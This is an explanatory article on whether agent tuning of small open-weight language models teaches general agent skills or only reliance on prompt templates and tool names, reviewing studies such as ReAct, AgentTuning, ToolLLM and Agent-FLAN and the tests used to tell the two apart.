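# Do 7B and 13B open-weight language models learn general agent skills or only their prompt templates?

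## Small open-weight models, agents and agent tuning

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually given as their count, so "7B" means seven billion parameters. Models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters are small by present standards, and much of their appeal is that they run on ordinary hardware. Alibaba's 2026 model Qwen3.5-9B needs about 6 GB of memory when its parameters are rounded to four bits each, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026). "Open" here refers only to the weights. None of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires, so outsiders often cannot check what a model was trained on.

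Developers increasingly run such models as agents, which work through a task in several steps by calling tools and reading the results. The small models of 2023 were very poor at this. Agent tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on records of completed agent tasks or with rewards for completing them, greatly raised their test scores. Researchers disagree about whether the tuned models learned a general skill of acting towards a goal or learned to respond to the particular wording, tool names and layout of the training prompts. The answer matters to anyone deploying such a model because the prompts and tools of a real application rarely match those of the training set.

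### The agent loop

The usual design goes back to *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues. At step $t$ the agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which contains every observation it has received and every action it has taken so far. The language model serves as the policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given that context. ReAct enlarges the set of actions $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the set of all pieces of text. An element of $L$, called a thought, doesn't change the environment or produce an observation, but it is added to the context and so can influence the next action. In its simplest form, the agent repeats a loop of thought, action and observation.

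Yao and colleagues tested their method, ReAct, mostly by prompting models rather than training them. They put one or two solved examples into the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and its success rate on a household game was 34 percentage points higher than that of earlier systems trained on thousands of tasks. With the smaller 8B and 62B versions of PaLM, however, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. After fine-tuning on 3,000 records of successful attempts, ReAct was the best of the four, and the fine-tuned 8B model beat the 62B model under every prompting method. There was therefore already evidence in 2022 for training small agents rather than prompting them.

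### What the model reads and writes

The table below shows the parts of a short invented prompt in the style of ALFWorld, a text game set in a house. The last row is the text the model should produce next.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instructions | You are in a house. Complete the task by giving one command at a time. Reply in two lines, the first starting with "Thought:" and the second with "Action:". |
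| List of actions | go to [place]; open [object]; take [object] from [place]; put [object] on [place]; heat [object] with [appliance] |
| Goal | Put a hot mug on the desk. |
| Observation | You are at countertop 1. On it you see mug 2 and spoon 1. |
| Expected output | Thought: I need the mug before I can heat it. Action: take mug 2 from countertop 1 |

The prompt template is the part of the prompt that stays the same from task to task: the instructions, the list of actions, and the order and layout. The goal and the observation fill its slots. Many templates also contain solved examples. In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the model a task description and one successful example before the task. ReAct's ALFWorld prompts had two examples, both of the same type as the new task. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) points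 out that the ReAct paper gave no reason for this choice.

An experimenter can change one row without changing the house. Replacing "one command at a time" with "a command per reply" changes only the instructions. Renaming "take" to "grab" changes the list of actions and the correct output, but the right decision is still to pick up the mug. Setting a new goal in the same house changes the task but keeps the template.

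Agents that work with software usually receive their actions as tool definitions. A tool definition gives a tool's name, its description and its parameters. By default the model sees nothing else about a tool in the simulated office that Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built, not even the label that marks a call as irreversible. The household command would look like this, with the definition first and the model's call second:

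```
{"name": "take", "description": "Pick up an object.",
 "parameters": {"object": "string", "place": "string"}}

{"name": "take", "arguments": {"object": "mug 2", "place": "countertop 1"}}
```

The syntax of the second item is the call format. Qwen models write this kind of JSON between a pair of markers, which the surrounding program uses to find the call before running it. Other models use different formats, and a call in the wrong format may fail even when the tool and the arguments are right.

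The prompt also includes a chat template, which comes with the model rather than the task and marks where the system's, the user's and the model's own text begin and end. The models released with *AgentTuning* are built on Meta's Llama 2 and use its chat format, with one fixed system prompt about being a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. If every test began with that prompt, the tests would not reveal a habit that depended on it.

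### Imitation and reward

Agent tuning comes in two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from records of completed tasks, each an alternating series of inputs $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ and responses $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded responses as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_i)$$

The responses usually come from a stronger model. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate most of theirs, kept mainly the runs that earned full reward, and ended with 1,866 records. *AgentBank* (2024) expanded the approach to more than 50,000 records from 16 tasks. The formula does not distinguish the decision from the format in which it is written. In the mug example, the word "Action:" contributes to the sum in the same way as the choice of the mug over the spoon.

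In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the responses that led to high scores more likely. The model has no reference text to copy, although designers often reward correct formatting. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-8B to pick the tools that a complex request needs. The trained model outperformed the 402-billion-parameter Llama-4-Maverick on ToolBench, a test of that ability.

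### Recurring environments and benchmarks

Six names come up again and again in this literature:

- ALFWorld is a household text game with six types of task: putting an object somewhere, cleaning, heating or cooling it first, examining it, and putting two objects in place.
- ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments, such as boiling a liquid or testing whether a material conducts electricity.
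- BabyAI is a grid of rooms in which the agent follows short instructions, for example to fetch a key of a given colour; language models get the grid as text.
- AgentBench is a set of eight environments, ALFWorld among them, that also covers an operating system, databases, a knowledge graph, games and the web.
- AgentBoard is a set of nine tasks, including the three environments above, with a score for partial progress as well as for success.
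- The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a test of tool calls.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) converts a model's function call into a syntax tree, a diagram of its structure, and checks the tree. This makes it possible to grade calls to thousands of functions without running them. Other parts of the benchmark cover multi-turn conversations and cases where no available function fits and the model should decline to call one.

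### From the 2023 gap to the models of 2026

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated in 2023, made clear how poorly small models performed. It tested 29 models and rescaled the results so that the average score in each environment was 1. GPT-4 scored 4.01 overall, while Llama 2 scored 0.77 at 13B and 0.34 at 7B. On the household tasks, GPT-4 succeeded 78% of the time, the 13B model 6% and the 7B model never.

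Many of the failures were basic. Averaged over all the models, 64% of household runs ended because the model gave a command outside the permitted set, and 53% of database runs ended because it broke the required format. Bad planning can also produce an invalid command, so these failures may not all come from trouble with the interface. Still, the figures suggest that a model could have gained a lot just by learning what a valid reply looks like.

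Six of the models that Liu and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, a size that has since become rare. Llama 3.1 goes from 8B straight to 70B, and the Qwen3.5 line goes from 9B to 27B. The newer Qwen3.8 weights, released in August 2026, are also a 27B model, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0...* (2026). A few models of 12 to 14 billion parameters remain, including Qwen3-14B, but findings about "13B agents" are usually about the Llama 2 generation.

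Most work now starts from Qwen and Llama models with 7B to 9B parameters. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report that Qwen2.5 models of up to 7B had more than 750 million downloads in 2025, and Llama 3.1 and 3.2 more than 500 million. Qwen has since pulled ahead as a base for further training. In 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 4.7 times as many as from Llama (quoted by Constellation Research). The models in *CAREFUL-Bench* (November 2026), a study that uses BFCL, are fairly representative of small open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Falcon3-7B and Granite-3.2-8B for general use, and Llama-xLAM-2-8B and Hammer2.1-7B, which their developers tuned for tool calls.

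The strongest recent small models are far better agents than their predecessors. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave Qwen3.5-9B a score of 32 on its general index, about double that of the next models under 10B. Qwen's developers report scores of 66.1 for the 9B model and 50.3 for the 4B version on the fourth version of BFCL. For comparison, *Salesforce Koa* (2026) lists 53.96 for GPT-4.1, a leading commercial model of early 2025, and 67.63 for the later GPT-5.5. Because these scores come from different testers, a difference of a point or two means little. Still, a 9B model is now at least in the range of commercial models on this test.

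Such scores depend heavily on the set-up. On τ²-bench, a test in which the agent serves a simulated customer under written company rules, Qwen reports 79.1 for Qwen3.5-9B. In *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how assistants trust their users, the same model scored 50.0 with the study's intervention set to zero (confidence interval 36.6 to 63.4). Qwen departed from the official set-up in one of the three domains, and *J-tau* (2026) notes that the choice of model to play the customer can also shift the result considerably. On *J-tau*'s Japanese version of the test, Qwen3.5-9B scored between 35.7 and 50.0 depending on the domain. Comparisons within one set-up are safer. In *TrustMI*, the older Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.6, well below Qwen3.5-9B, and the 70B Llama model did no better, at 22.8.

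Small open-weight models still fall behind stronger models on harder tasks. On DeepPlanning, a test of long plans, Qwen reports only 18.0 for its 9B model. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) grades how accurately and completely an agent states the findings of medical research. Under the study's strictest protocol, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.248 with tools, against 0.326 for the best open-weight model. It had scored 0.228 without tools, so acting as an agent raised its score by only 0.020. Even larger open-weight models can fall far behind. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), where agents must program other language models through their weights, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0 and the best open-weight agent, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 7.5.

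### Two explanations for the gains

The dispute began when agent tuning produced its first large gains. Llama 2 7B's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 2% to 84%, above GPT-4's, after tuning on a mixture that included ALFWorld. Starting in 2024, researchers reworded tuned models' prompts and renamed their tools, and some of the gains shrank.

One explanation, from Zeng and colleagues, is that Llama 2 already had a general capacity for agent tasks and that training on agent records activated it. As evidence, they note that the models made fewer invalid moves and repeated themselves less after tuning. On this view, the model has learned to connect goals, observations and actions, and should still be able to do so when the wording or the set of tools changes.

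The rival explanation is that tuning ties a model's behaviour to surface features of the training prompts. When the feature is the prompt's wording, this is called prompt overfitting. Models can also overfit to tool names. Kovalenko and Redchych cite the work behind the Hammer models, whose developers found that models overfit to the naming conventions of their training data and responded by masking function names during training. An overfitted model would do well on new tasks that look like the old ones but do worse when "take" becomes "grab".

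Both accounts may be true of the same model to different degrees, and high scores under the training template are consistent with either. The disappearance of elementary errors is also consistent with either, since a model that had only memorised the layout of its training prompts would also stop making format errors on prompts with that layout.

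## What would count as a skill rather than a memorised template

A model can score well under its training template through either general skill or memorisation, so an experimenter has to change the wording or what the tools do to tell which. A skilled agent should make the same choices when only the wording changes and adjust them when the tools work differently.

### A definition of prompt overfitting

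*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) formalises the prediction about wording. An agent has a goal $g$ and receives an observation $o$. A prompt formulation $P_i$ is a function that turns $g$ and $o$ into a prompt, and $P = \{P_1, \ldots, P_n\}$ is a set of such functions. The agent's policy $\pi$ produces a sequence of states and actions $\tau$, which earns a total reward $R_g(\tau)$.

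Every formulation in the set has to preserve information. Let $\pi^*$ be the best possible policy for an agent that sees the original goals and observations, and $\pi_i^*$ the best possible policy for an agent that sees them only through $P_i$. The condition is that both earn the same expected reward, for every goal and every formulation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_i^*(\tau \mid g)}[R_g(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi^*(\tau \mid g)}[R_g(\tau)]$$

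A policy trained on prompt template $P_i$ shows prompt overfitting if its expected reward is significantly lower on some other template $P_j$ in the set.

The test is fair only if both prompts carry the same information. If the new prompt left out the list of permitted commands, even a skilled agent would do worse, and we could not tell from the drop what the model had learned in training. With the same information, the task is equally solvable under both prompts, so any difference in performance has to come from the model.

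This condition is easy to break by accident. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports how often models call a tool under different wordings. For Qwen2.5 72B on tasks about graphs, the rate differed by 0.99, out of a possible 1, between the two most extreme wordings. But the wordings also differed in a clause about the output format, and the difference fell to 0.00 once every wording ended in the same sentence. The same correction reduced the difference from 0.69 to 0.09 for the smaller Llama 8B, but the difference rose from 0.10 to 0.21 for Qwen3 8B, so some sensitivity to wording can remain.

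Preserving information in this formal sense is a weak requirement because it concerns an ideal agent. A prompt written in a simple cipher would satisfy it, since an ideal agent could decode it. The formulations should therefore also be easy for an ordinary reader to follow. They may also differ in how helpful they are. In the household game that Aissi and colleagues used, the training prompt states the goal only as "clean the Kitchen", whereas a prose version explains that the agent should put misplaced things where they belong. Tuned models still did worse on the prose version, so a lack of explanation can't account for the drop.

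A single bad formulation is enough to meet the definition of prompt overfitting, so an experimenter who tries more formulations is more likely to find it. The definition also compares the tuned model only with itself. Suppose an untuned model scores 30% on $P_i$ and 10% on $P_j$, and tuning raises these scores to 80% and 60%. The tuned model meets the definition, even though tuning raised its score by 50 points under both prompts. To find out what the tuning taught, an experimenter also needs the untuned model's score under both prompts.

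### Ignoring what doesn't matter and noticing what does

An agent with a skill should ignore prompt changes that don't affect the task and respond to changes that do. Rewording tests alone can't show this, because an agent could pass all of them by ignoring the prompt.

Both kinds of test are older than language-model agents. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted them from software engineering to language models. In an invariance test, a change to the input should not affect the output. An example is replacing one place name with another in a customer's tweet about an airline. In a directional expectation test, the change should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet shouldn't make a program that rates sentiment rate it as more positive. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the tests with place names and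 34.6% of those with added insults.

An agent could pass one kind of test and fail the other. In an invented example, a customer asks a shopping assistant that has two tools what a lamp will cost with tax.

| Prompt | Tool definitions | Right tool | Tool chosen by name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | `get_price`: price with tax; `quote_item`: price before tax | `get_price` | `get_price` |
| Renamed | `fetch_price`: price with tax; `quote_item`: price before tax | `fetch_price` | `fetch_price` |
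| Redefined | `get_price`: price before tax; `quote_item`: price with tax | `quote_item` | `get_price` |

Suppose training teaches the assistant to pick the tool whose name is most like `get_price`. It still chooses correctly when the tool is renamed, because "fetch" and "get" mean nearly the same thing, and an experimenter who ran only that test might conclude that it understood its tools. But when the tools are redefined, it quotes the customer a price without tax. An assistant that read the descriptions would be right all three times.

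In experiments by Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), a 7B model trained by imitation kept 92% to 99% of its accuracy when tools were renamed with synonyms, but only 50% to 69% when a familiar name came with a description that ruled out its old use.

Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, offer a mathematical account of why one kind of change can't settle the matter. They study models that estimate speeds from video. Suppose a system receives $n$ positive numbers $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ and reports

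$$\pi(v) = \kappa \prod_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\theta_i}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant and the exponent $\theta_i$ measures how much the report depends on input $i$. An exponent of zero means that the system ignores that input. If an experimenter multiplies each input by some factor $a_i$, the report changes by a factor $r$ that satisfies

$$\log r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i \log a_i$$

Each experiment thus yields one equation in $n$ unknowns, so finding all the exponents takes at least $n$ independent experiments. Making the same change larger only repeats an equation. Prompts aren't lists of numbers, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but the difficulty is the same. An agent may use a tool's name, its description, the goal and the latest observation, and no number of renaming experiments will measure how much it uses the description.

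Khanbayov and colleagues also work out the highest score a model could reach without using the input in question. If a test mixes several conditions with different right answers, and nothing else in the input reveals which condition applies, such a model can score no higher than the share of the most common condition. For the shopping assistant, a test with equal numbers of training prompts and redefined prompts would limit an assistant that ignored descriptions to 50%. Using only redefined prompts would make a much weaker test, because an assistant that had merely learned to avoid `get_price` would get full marks.

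An experimenter can also keep the tools the same and change the request. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 120 pairs of related requests that need different tools from the same list, and uses them to evaluate five methods for reducing wrong tool calls. In 37% to 50% of the cases where a method corrected an error on one request, it introduced a new error on the paired request. A model that had only shifted its preference from one tool to another would produce this pattern, and a test without the second request would count the shift as an improvement.

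### From a reworded request to a new domain

Lv and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift that an agent may face: changes in the user's query ($\Delta Q$), the set of tools ($\Delta A$), the feedback that tools return ($\Delta O$) and the whole domain ($\Delta D$). They divide the tool shift into surface drift, where only names change; semantic conflict, where a familiar name gets a new meaning; and structural reconfiguration, where tools merge, split or depend on each other in a new order. The table orders the shifts roughly by how much of the task changes, with examples from their tests of an assistant that looks up places in Beijing.

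| Shift | Example | Right response | What success supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A plain request for a distance becomes a question about "the meter gap" | Same calls | The agent recognises the request without its usual phrasing |
| Tools: surface drift | `search_map_coordinates` becomes `lookup_location_latlong` | Same decision, new name | The agent doesn't need the exact names from training |
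| Tools: semantic conflict | A familiar tool's description forbids its former use | Different tool | The agent reads descriptions and trusts them over names |
| Tools: structural reconfiguration | One new tool does the work of two | Different plan | The agent plans with the tools it has instead of replaying a sequence |
| Feedback | A tool reports that it is unavailable and names a replacement | Different next step | The agent uses results to decide what to do next |
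| Domain | Looking up addresses becomes registering for medical care | Same plan, new tools | The agent can carry a known plan into a new vocabulary |

The rewordings of Aissi and colleagues belong at the top of this table, although they change the fixed template rather than the user's request.

The claim in the last row is narrower than the word "domain" suggests. Lv and colleagues replaced each of their twelve tools with a medical counterpart but kept the dependencies between them, so an agent that had learned to go from a telephone number to a name to a location could reuse that chain. Some of the new names also resemble the old ones, as when `search_map_coordinates` became `get_medical_facility_coords`. Success is good evidence that the agent isn't tied to its training vocabulary, but little evidence that it could devise a plan it had never seen.

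Success in one row also does not imply success in the rows before it. The same paper's model trained by reinforcement learning kept 96% of its accuracy in the medical domain but only 67% when the original requests were padded with irrelevant text. A researcher who had tested only the new domain could reasonably have expected padding to do no harm. A claim about general skill should therefore specify which of these changes the agent has withstood.

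Failures are harder to trace to a particular skill than successes. Because early steps affect later ones, a misread request can lead to a bad sequence of calls that looks like poor planning. The final score doesn't show where the error began, so someone has to read the calls.

### Objections

Using a format correctly is itself a valuable skill, because a program can't run a call that it can't parse. Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, accept this, but they distinguish interface alignment, or producing calls in the form the scorer requires, from procedural transfer, or learning a way of solving tasks that works elsewhere. They studied advice added to prompts rather than tuning, but their standards of evidence would apply to both. They attribute a gain to interface alignment if it disappears when the scorer accepts equivalent names for the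 same field, or if instructions about format alone produce it. To count as procedural, a gain must also exceed what generic advice of the same length achieves and persist when the researchers change how they produce the advice. To count as transfer, it must also persist under another output format or on another benchmark.

Some of their gains didn't meet the standard. On API-Bank, which tests calls to software interfaces, scores with generic advice were within half a percentage point of scores with advice drawn from successful attempts at the same benchmark.

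A model's use of formats can also be general or memorised, and the two-sided test applies to both cases. If a prompt asks for the tool's name under the key "function" instead of "name", a model that can follow formats in general will switch, while one that has memorised a single format will keep writing "name", which a perfect score under the training prompt would not have revealed.

Another objection is that tuning may only bring out what pretraining put there, which is roughly what Zeng and colleagues believe about Llama 2. An ability is new if no prompt could have produced the behaviour before training. If some prompt would have worked, training elicits the ability by making the behaviour the default.

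There is evidence that small models have more ability with tools than their ordinary scores reveal. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) gave a model a tool's description and asked it 32 times to suggest a name. They then renamed the tool to the suggestion with the most near-duplicates among the others. Without any training, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at choosing tools from 58.1% to 68.6% on RoTBench, a test of robustness in tool use. Its accuracy at identifying the right parameters rose only from 17.1% to 18.1%, so unfamiliar names weren't the main problem there.

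Aissi and colleagues found that tuning on one prompt formulation at least doubled their models' best success rates in the household game, but barely changed their accuracy on questions about which object suits a household task, which went from 48.7% to 49.0%. Accuracy at counting objects rose from 8.8% to 13.4%, which is still poor. These results fit the view that tuning mostly elicits abilities the models already had. They also fit the view that the models learned how to act in the game, since it is possible to get better at a task without getting better at answering questions about it.

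Knowing whether tuning elicited an existing ability or created a new one doesn't tell us whether the ability depends on the template. Either kind may appear under any sensible prompt or only under the training template. The same tests for template dependence apply to both, and they are easier to carry out than a proof that training created a new ability, which would require showing that no prompt could have elicited it from the original model. The distinction matters more for cost, because better tool names may replace some of the tuning if the model already has the ability.

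The strongest objection is that tool names carry information. Programmers choose them to convey what a tool does, and a sensible person would guess the purpose of `get_price` from its name. An agent that did the same would be making good use of its prompt.

Qi and colleagues' results suggest that relying on names leads to errors when the available tools differ from those a model prefers. They removed the tool list, sampled each model's call ten times per request, and used the share of the most common tool to measure the strength of the model's preference. This share averaged between 0.61 and 0.78 across six models, so the models' choices were fairly consistent even without a tool list. When the actual tools matched these preferences, errors were rare however strong the preference was. When the correct tool had a different name and a rewritten description, errors rose with the strength of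 the preference. A name is reasonable evidence about a tool, but a skilled agent should revise its choice when the description contradicts the name or another tool fits better.

Replacing names with random strings is a fair test only if the descriptions contain everything the names conveyed. Otherwise the replacement removes information, and even an ideal agent might do worse.

Reliance on tool names also doesn't have to come from agent tuning. Qi and colleagues replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one with a different name, and tested general-purpose models that had received no extra training for the experiment. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of wrong tool choices rose from 22.7% to 50.4%, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 19.4% to 47.5%. An experimenter who tested only a tuned model with renamed tools could easily blame the tuning for a reliance on names that the model already had.

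## Testing on tasks and tools left out of training

The usual test for general skill is to leave some tasks, tools or environments out of training and try the tuned model on them. This detects memorised solutions but may miss dependence on the prompt template.

### What a split leaves out

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, distinguish in-domain tests from cross-domain tests. Let $T_i$ be the set of tasks in environment $i$. For an in-domain test, the experimenter divides each set into two parts with no task in common:

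$$T_i = T_i^{\text{train}} \cup T_i^{\text{val}}, \qquad T_i^{\text{train}} \cap T_i^{\text{val}} = \emptyset$$

Some tests give the model new tasks in environments it was trained in. A cross-domain test uses only environments that were left out of training. Tests with new tools often fall between these two, since the surrounding program stays the same.

| Split by | Example | What success supports |
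|---|---|---|
| Task | Cooling a mug after training on heating one | The agent hasn't just memorised whole solutions |
| Tool | Calling a weather service after training on other services | The agent can use a definition it has never read before |
| Environment | Shopping online after training in a household | Something the agent learned is useful elsewhere |

Tests on held-out tasks can be very easy to pass if those tasks closely resemble the training tasks. Zeng and colleagues found that 6 of their 50 ALFWorld test tasks overlapped heavily with their training text. One test task was to put a cooled mug in the coffee machine, and a training task was to do the same with a heated mug.

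Split names can also be misleading. ALFWorld's official "unseen" split contains rooms with new layouts, so *MemCo* (2026) calls it the held-out layout split. Results on it are a poor guide to performance in other environments. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model trained with ordinary RL on ALFWorld completed 66.7% of the tasks in the unseen split but only 5.7% of the tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

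### New tools

*ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested small models on tools absent from their training. The project used OpenAI's models to simulate the user, the assistant and the tools, which produced 3,938 examples involving 426 tools. It then fine-tuned the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, an ordinary chat model, on these examples. In tests on eleven real web services, GPT-4 judged 55.3% of the 7B model's attempts acceptable, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning. The 13B model rose from 12.3% to 61.4%, and GPT-3.5 scored 72.8%.

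Learning to reply in the required form probably accounts for some of this gain. To test the effect of variety, Tang and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed and drew them from 10, 40, 100 or 400 tools. Vicuna 13B scored 16 on the simulated test tools before this training, 51 after training on 10 tools and 70 after training on 400. Both trained versions had the same amount of practice with the format, so the 19-point difference between them suggests that variety taught the model something beyond the format. Still, training on 10 tools was apparently enough for most of the improvement.

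Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) worked on a much larger scale in *ToolLLM*. They used ChatGPT to build ToolBench, a dataset of 126,486 solved requests involving 16,464 functions of real web services, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on it to produce ToolLLaMA. Their tests had three levels: new requests for known tools, new tools from a known category (such as sport or finance), and new tools from a new category. On requests that needed a single tool, ToolLLaMA passed 57.0%, 61.0% and 62.0% of the tests at these levels.

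The lack of any decline is good evidence that ToolLLaMA wasn't relying on memorised tool names. ChatGPT's pass rates were similar, at 54.5%, 65.0% and 60.5%, so ToolLLaMA kept roughly the same position relative to it at every level. This makes it less likely that the new tools came with easier requests. However, the prompts included the right functions, so the model had to use them but didn't have to find them.

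Vicuna and another chat model, Alpaca, passed none of the tests. Qin and colleagues concluded that ordinary instruction tuning doesn't cover tool use. But the models could have failed every test just because they had trouble with the call format, so their scores are an uninformative baseline.

APIBench was a more demanding test. It covers calls to machine-learning libraries and comes from another research group. When the prompt supplied the right function, ToolLLaMA wrote correct calls 86% to 89% of the time. The best version of Gorilla, a 7B model fine-tuned on APIBench's training data, did so 89% to 94% of the time. ToolLLaMA came close to Gorilla even though APIBench's tools and instructions differ from ToolBench's, which would be hard to explain if ToolLLaMA had learned only ToolBench's functions.

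### AgentTuning

*AgentTuning* made the first strong claim that small models could carry agent skills into new environments. Zeng and colleagues drew their training records from six environments: ALFWorld (336 records), WebShop (351), a knowledge graph (324), an operating system (195), databases (538), and Mind2Web, which consists of tasks on real websites (122). The held-out test covered six more:

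- ScienceWorld.
- MiniWoB++, a set of small computer tasks.
- WebArena, a set of realistic websites.
- HotpotQA.
- ReWOO, in which the agent reasons without seeing the results of its tool calls.
- A digital card game.

The training mixture also contained ordinary conversations that users had had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If $D_{\text{agent}}$ is the set of agent records and $D_{\text{general}}$ the set of conversations, training maximises

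$$J(\theta) = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{agent}}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] + (1-\eta)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{general}}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

where $x$ is the prompt with the history so far, $y$ is the response, and $\eta$ is the weight on agent data. Zeng and colleagues tried values of $\eta$ from 0 to 1 on the 7B model and chose 0.2 because it gave the best held-out score. The held-out tasks therefore stayed out of the training data but still influenced the recipe, which may have raised the reported scores somewhat.

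The table gives the overall scores, rescaled in the same way as those in *AgentBench*. "Both" is the published model, AgentLM.

| Training data | 7B held-in | 7B held-out | 13B held-in | 13B held-out | 70B held-in | 70B held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2 chat) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Agent records only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 1.57 | 0.10 | 2.47 | 0.87 |
| Conversations only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
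| Both | 1.96 | 0.67 | 2.11 | 0.78 | 2.55 | 1.40 |

AgentLM's score on held-out tasks was 76% higher than Llama 2 chat's at 7B, 57% higher at 13B and 176% higher at 70B. The 70B model almost matched GPT-3.5, which scored 1.49. The claim that AgentLM has general agent ability rested on these results.

The third row undermines that claim for the two smaller sizes. Training on conversations alone brought the 7B model to 0.64 and the 13B model to 0.81. Adding the agent records changed these scores by +0.03 and −0.03. The agent records clearly helped on held-out tasks only at 70B, where they raised the score from 0.98 to 1.40. Zeng and colleagues noticed this pattern and suggested that good generalisation may require a certain model size. A reader who compared AgentLM only with Llama 2 chat would credit the agent records with a gain that ordinary chat data could produce.

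The individual task scores also make the 7B model's improvement look less general. More than half of the increase in its overall held-out score came from MiniWoB++, where its score rose from 0 to 28.9. It also improved on ScienceWorld (5.9 to 13.7), the card game (0 to 7.0) and, slightly, ReWOO, but did marginally worse on HotpotQA and WebArena. Before tuning, the 13B model scored 19.6 on MiniWoB++ and the 70B model only 0.7. The largest model is unlikely to have been so much worse at simple computer tasks, so invalid replies or refusals probably explain many of the failures on MiniWoB++.

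Training on agent records alone lowered held-out scores at the small sizes to about 0.1. The 7B model's score on general tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and conversation also fell, from 0.63 to 0.22. The model had lost much more than its flexibility about prompts, so we can't tell from the held-out score how much of the drop came from overfitting to the agent template and how much from the loss of general ability.

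### Agent-FLAN

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-FLAN*, blamed the form of the training data. Agent records mix the content of a decision with a rigid format, such as ReAct's labels and JSON arguments, that differs from the conversations chat models are trained on. During training, the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) fell quickly to 0.04 on the formatted text but remained at 0.54 on the content. They concluded that the model overfits the format and fails to learn the reasoning.

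The loss curves alone don't establish this. Any competent model soon learns to predict a fixed label such as "Action:". A thought can be worded in many reasonable ways, so the loss on thoughts should stay higher even if the model reasons well.

Agent-FLAN provides better evidence. It rewrote the training records as ordinary dialogue. In each one, the model explains what it wants to do, an inserted question asks for the details of the call, and the model answers. Training doesn't score the inserted questions, so the model isn't trained to reproduce them. Rewriting the records raised Llama 2 7B's score on T-Eval, a step-by-step test of tool use, from 61.8 to 64.9, and its score on HotpotQA from 25.4 to 27.9.

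Chen and colleagues then divided the data by the ability it exercises: following a format, reasoning, choosing a tool, or filling in the tool's parameters. Halving the reasoning data lowered the T-Eval score by 1.1 points, while halving the format data raised it by 1.0. A reweighted mixture scored 66.3 with about half as many tokens (pieces of text) as the full dialogue data, so the gains didn't come just from more training text. The final recipe kept 10% of the data in ReAct format and added 2,000 examples of following requested formats, so the model could still write in a rigid format when a prompt required one.

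Chen and colleagues also observed that tuned models called tools when they shouldn't. A model might invent a function that the prompt didn't offer, or answer an ordinary question with a tool call. The training data contained requests with suitable tools and conversations without tools, but no requests that needed an unavailable tool and no ordinary requests in prompts that listed tools. Chen and colleagues therefore added negative examples of both kinds. On Agent-H, a test they built for this problem, the 7B model's score rose from 84.5 to 89.1, while its T-Eval score barely changed.

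The complete method averaged 41.7 on five held-out tests, against 38.2 for a version of AgentTuning retrained with the same amount of data.

| Held-out test | Llama 2 7B | AgentTuning, retrained | Agent-FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 22.6 | 25.4 | 28.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 5.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| WebArena | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| T-Eval | 27.4 | 61.8 | 66.0 |
| Agent-H | 78.7 | 84.5 | 89.1 |

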